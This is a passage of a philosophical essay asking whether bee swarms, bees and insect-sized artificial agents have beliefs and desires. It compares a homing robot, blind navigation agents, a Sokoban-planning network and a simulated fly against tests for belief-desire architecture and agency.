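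This objection is weaker than the word "only" makes it sound, because the number of scouts at a site helps determine when the swarm leaves. The five-box experiment showed this by spreading the scouts out. An observer could also calculate the scouts' average age, but the swarm never uses that number.

The objection is stronger if it means that the count has no parts. List and Pettit's work on human groups shows what is missing. Suppose three scouts each judge whether a cavity is large and whether it is dry, and consider it suitable only if it is both.

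| | Large? | Dry? | Suitable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scout 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Scout 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the swarm were a committee that took a majority vote on each question, it would hold that the cavity was large and dry but not suitable. List and Pettit argue that a group agent must avoid such contradictions, so its beliefs can't always be decided by counting its members' beliefs. A swarm never has this problem, because its scouts report only how good a cavity is overall. The swarm has no state for "large" that it could combine with "dry" or reuse in thinking about another site. Each dance does combine a direction with a distance, but individual bees produce and use that combination, not the swarm as a whole.

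### Must believers in bee minds accept swarm minds?

Someone who accepts Carruthers' argument can consistently hold that bees have beliefs and swarms don't. His account requires several goals, and beliefs with parts that can recombine, whereas a swarm choosing a nest has one goal and a count for each site. Being made of bees isn't enough to exclude a swarm, because Carruthers doesn't require neurons or a single body.

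This is harder for anyone who sets a lower standard for belief in bees. If representing a place and acting on it is enough for belief, the swarm qualifies too. Dennett would probably say that a swarm believes site A is best and wants a good home, since this predicts where it will go with much less effort than following hundreds of scouts.

None of these positions implies that a swarm feels anything. List argues that group agents probably lack experience even if they have beliefs and desires. He relies on integrated information theory, which holds that consciousness depends on how tightly a system's parts are bound together. The theory is disputed, but if it is right, any experience would belong to the individual bees, because the neurons inside one bee exchange signals far more densely than the bees in a swarm.

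## Artificial agents of insect size

If a belief doesn't have to be a state of neurons or of a single body, a machine could have one too. Researchers have built artificial agents about as complex as an insect's brain. They can read, copy and change these agents' memories in ways that nobody can yet manage with a bee.

### What counts as the same size?

An artificial neural network is made of units, which are simple stand-ins for neurons, and the connections between them. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them set how strongly one unit affects another. Treating each parameter as a synapse can be badly misleading.

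In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) describe a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban and has 1.29 million parameters. About 820,000 of these link its last layer to the part that chooses a move. The network applies most of the other 470,000 at each of the board's 100 squares. If each use counted as a separate connection, these would make roughly 47 million connections, not far from the number of synapses mapped in a fly's brain.

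Shiu and colleagues' simulation of the fly's brain has about 50 million synapses, but they adjusted only one number to make it work.

| | Neurons or units | Synapses or connections | Parameters set by training or fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly brain | 139,255 | 54.5 million | – |
| Honeybee brain | 810,000 to 960,000 | Not yet mapped | – |
| Blind navigation agent | 1,536 | About 5.6 million | About 5.6 million |
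| Sokoban network | 9,600 | Roughly 47 million | 1.29 million |
| Simulated fly brain | About 140,000 | About 50 million | 1 |

Synapses also change as an insect learns, whereas the parameters of the networks in the table stay fixed once training ends. A network can therefore store information from a task only in the activity of its units.

Large language models are a poor comparison for insects. They have billions of parameters, and they learn from human writing, which is full of people explaining what they believe and want. A model can reproduce such explanations whether or not it has beliefs of its own, so we can learn little from its conversation about what a system the size of a bee's brain could do.

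### A robot that finds its way home

Stone and colleagues tested their model of the bee's path-integration circuit on a robot. PBS's *Bee-Brained Robot Reveals Nature's Navigation Secrets* reports that a smartphone powered the robot and a 360-degree camera gave it roughly a bee's view. The researchers sent the robot out on a random route, and the circuit brought it directly back to its starting point.

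The robot can head for a place that it can't sense, and its circuit can combine any direction with any distance. But its home vector is both its information and its goal. Only the robot's own movements change that vector, so nothing that happens at the starting point can weaken its tendency to return.

This makes the robot a useful check on claims about insects. If all an animal can do is return straight to where it started, we can count that as evidence of belief only if we are willing to say that the robot has beliefs too.

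### A memory of a house the agent can't see

Other agents learn to navigate by reinforcement learning, without a circuit copied from an insect. Haas's *Reinforcement learning* describes the problem as how an agent can improve its behaviour by learning from its interactions with its environment. The agent gets a numerical reward for some of its actions, and training makes rewarding actions more likely.

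Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained an agent in computer copies of real houses. It could move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees either way, or stop. It sensed only its position and heading relative to its starting point. It had to reach a place at a given distance and direction, much as a bee does after following another bee's dance, but with walls in the way.

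The agent reached the target 95% of the time in houses it had never been in. Its paths scored 63% for efficiency, where 100% would mean always taking the shortest route. An agent using a simple rule inspired by insects, which was to head for the target and follow any wall in the way, scored only 46%, even when it was given the direction to turn at each wall.

The blind agent depended on its memory. When the researchers let it use only its latest observation, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they allowed it more observations, up to about the last thousand.

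To find out what the memory contained, the researchers let one agent reach its target, then copied its final memory into a second agent at the original starting point. The second agent took shortcuts that avoided the first one's detours. Its efficiency was 85%, about 13 points higher than when an agent started with an empty memory. The copied memory was just as useful for travelling in the opposite direction.

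A separate network could also reconstruct a rough floor plan from the agent's memory, including some places the agent hadn't visited. These reconstructions overlapped with the real plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. The researchers found no convincing evidence of such maps in agents that could see, which may have had easier ways to solve the task.

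They call the memory a map because it allows shortcuts, but they don't claim that it is a full cognitive map. The agent's sensor always gives its exact position relative to the start, so unlike a displaced bee, the agent doesn't have to recognise where it is. It doesn't even have to do its own path integration.

*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (Li and Liu, 2025) describes a smaller agent with 128 memory units, which could see only the squares around it. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. Each time it got there, the researchers put it back at the start with its memory intact, and its routes became shorter. When they disturbed the patterns of activity most closely related to its routes, its paths became twice as long and it succeeded half as often. The agent was therefore using the information the researchers had found in its memory.

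### Plans for pushing boxes

In Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. A good player needs to think ahead, because boxes can't be pulled and one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible.

In 2019 Arthur Guez and colleagues designed a network that became very good at the game, although nobody had given it a model of the rules to plan with. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this design. Each of its three layers has 32 numbers for each square. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple program, to predict from the numbers for one square whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction.

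The probe did much better with these numbers than with the picture of the board, so it wasn't just computing the moves itself. Its predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box would go to which target.

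To show that the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues altered them. They designed puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then added the pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way 99% of the time and pushed a box the long way 81% of the time. With random patterns of similar strength, it did so 28% and 4% of the time. In the examples they show, the rest of the plan also shifted to the long route, although they had changed only part of it.

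Taufeeque and colleagues found that a similar network's plans predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The network sometimes walked in circles before pushing anything. Its plans changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times, so it seems to have learned to circle to gain time to plan. This is much stronger evidence of planning than anyone has for a jumping spider, which may remember only where its detour begins.

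In 2024 the team found no clear sign that the network compared different plans. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced how the network makes its plans. Activity spreads from square to square along possible routes. If a route runs into a wall, negative activity travels back along the route and erases it. When two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

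They also found that the network doesn't value exactly what its training rewarded. Training deducted 0.1 points for each step, so a long route should have been worth less than a short one. But activity along a route doesn't fall with its length, and the network usually chooses short routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. Evolution can produce a similar mismatch in an animal, since a bee seeks nectar rather than the spread of its genes.

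### A simulated fly

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean dust from its antennae, and then eating. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported the company's claim that it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The company combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model with an existing model of a fly's body, which has 87 joints. The two models exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. A real fly's brain could send more than 1,000 kinds of signal down to its body, and the company used a handful of these to control turning, speed, grooming and feeding. It set by hand how strongly each one affects the body.

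Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs for the simulated brain. Eon Systems compares this to driving a car, where the driver uses a wheel and pedals and leaves the details to the engine. This leaves out a lot, because local circuits control much of a fly's behaviour, as The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* explains. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Neural Networks Enable Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Drosophila* turned the fly's wiring diagram itself into a network that makes a simulated fly walk and turn.

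The Eon fly is the most insect-like of these systems but the worst candidate for having beliefs and desires. It follows taste cues present at the time and still largely lacks hunger and learning.

### How the systems do on the tests

| Test | Homing robot | Blind navigation agent | Sokoban network | Simulated fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate information and goal states | Fails | Partly: one memory serves journeys in both directions, but the agent has no changing needs | Fails: its one goal never changes | Fails |
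| Use away from the stimulus | Passes | Passes | Partly: it plans distant pushes, but always sees the whole board | Fails |
| Correction by evidence | Fails | Partly: it changes its route after hitting a wall, but has only one kind of evidence | Passes: it changes its plan when a route is blocked | Fails |
| Recombination of parts | Partly: any direction with any distance | Not tested | Passes the weaker form: any direction of push at any square | Fails |
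| Sensitivity to changed value | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Causal understanding | Fails | Not tested | Partly: it has learned what a push does | Fails |

All four agents fail the test of changed value, which crickets, honeybees and flies have passed in some form. If an experimenter stopped giving the Sokoban network points for placing boxes, it would go on pushing boxes until someone retrained it, because the points were only part of its training and it has no input that reports them. For the same reason, it only partly passes the causal test. It has learned where a box goes when pushed, but it wouldn't stop pushing if it received the points without doing so.

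The network makes long plans, though the evidence that bees do so is weak. But it always plans for the same goal, while there is fairly good evidence that insects pursue more than one.

### Is learning enough to make an agent?

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) asks the more basic question of whether a machine can be an agent at all. He starts from a theory by Fred Dretske. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at red pellets. A state in its visual system now makes it peck, and does so because that state has correlated with red pellets in the past. Dretske thinks this is enough for the state to count as a belief and the pecking as an action.

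Butlin objects that a program that has learned to label photographs would also qualify. It has internal states that correlate with pandas, and it has learned to answer "panda" because of them, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. He therefore adds that an agent must be able to do things because they lead to success later. For example, the Sokoban network loses 0.6 points by taking a six-step detour around a box and gets no immediate reward, but the detour may be the only way to place the box on its target. Reinforcement learning can teach an agent to make such detours, while training a program to label one photograph at a time can't.

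By this standard, the Sokoban network and the navigation agents are agents, but the homing robot isn't, because it has learned nothing. The simulated fly is harder to classify. It doesn't learn either, but its wiring comes from a real fly, and Butlin allows that the right kind of history could involve natural selection as well as learning.

Being an agent in this sense doesn't require the belief-desire architecture. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin argues that some artificial systems go further and act for reasons, because they use a model of their surroundings to look ahead. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) argues that every agent, natural or artificial, must have a similar ability to model what would happen if it acted in different ways. There is a reasonable case that the Sokoban network does this, and arguably a stronger case than for a bee that simply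 flies to a remembered place.

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks it is more informative to rate a system on five separate scales:

- how far it pursues goals
- how far it starts its own behaviour and learns for itself
- how much it can affect the world without help
- how far ahead it can plan
- whether it acts for reasons.

A bee would rate higher than the Sokoban network for its effect on the world, since the network acts only inside a game, but the network may well rate higher for planning. Rating the two qualities separately avoids having to decide which is more of an agent overall.

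Dung is stricter than Butlin about acting for reasons. He thinks looking ahead with a model isn't enough, and suggests that a system may also need to think about its reasons and accept or reject them. This requirement would probably exclude bees as well as all four machines. His conditions for belief are close to those of Carruthers and Bennett, and don't include it.

### Does a desire need a living body?

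Some philosophers think machines like these lack something more basic than the right architecture, namely goals of their own. So-called enactivists think a bacterium that swims away from a poison has such goals, at least in a minimal sense, because it is keeping itself alive. The Sokoban network's designers chose its goal of getting boxes onto targets, and nothing happens to the network if it fails.

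This difference is real, but it is less clear that desire depends on it. A forager bee collects far more nectar than she will ever eat, so her own survival doesn't explain most of her trips. If her colony's needs or evolution explain them, then her goal also comes from outside her, much as the network's goal comes from its training.

A robot that had to find a charger to keep running could also have needs of a kind. A philosopher who denied that it wanted to recharge would have to explain why a need for food can give rise to a desire when a need for electricity can't. One answer is that a living body constantly repairs and rebuilds itself, whereas a robot can be left with a flat battery for a year and then run again once it is charged. But it isn't obvious why this difference should affect whether a state counts as a desire.

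Philosophers who tie desire to feeling, as Galen Strawson does, can accept that a bee wants nectar and deny that a machine wants anything, if they have reason to think the bee feels something and the machine doesn't.

### Crediting the bee and denying the machine

People's reasons for crediting bees with beliefs and desires determine whether they can consistently deny them to machines. If they credit bees because bees fly straight home, they have to credit the robot too. If they follow Dennett and credit bees because talk of beliefs and desires helps predict what bees do, they should also be willing to say that the Sokoban network wants the boxes on the targets.

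Someone who follows Carruthers can consistently deny that any of the four machines has the belief-desire architecture, because none combines stored information with several changing goals. But it would be easy to build a machine that does. Suppose a delivery robot keeps a list of where to find a charger, a parcel store and a repair bench. It checks its battery, load and wheels, and goes to whichever place meets its most urgent need. If it finds the charger gone, or gets a message that someone has moved the charger, it changes the list.

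This robot would use one memory for different needs, head for places it couldn't sense, accept corrections from more than one source and store any item with any location. It would stop going to the charger when its battery was full. It would pass every test in the table except causal understanding, which Carruthers doesn't require, and a student could write the program in an afternoon.

Carruthers could reply that a bee has far more kinds of belief and desire than this robot, which has three needs and a short list. But that is only a difference in number, which a longer list would remove.
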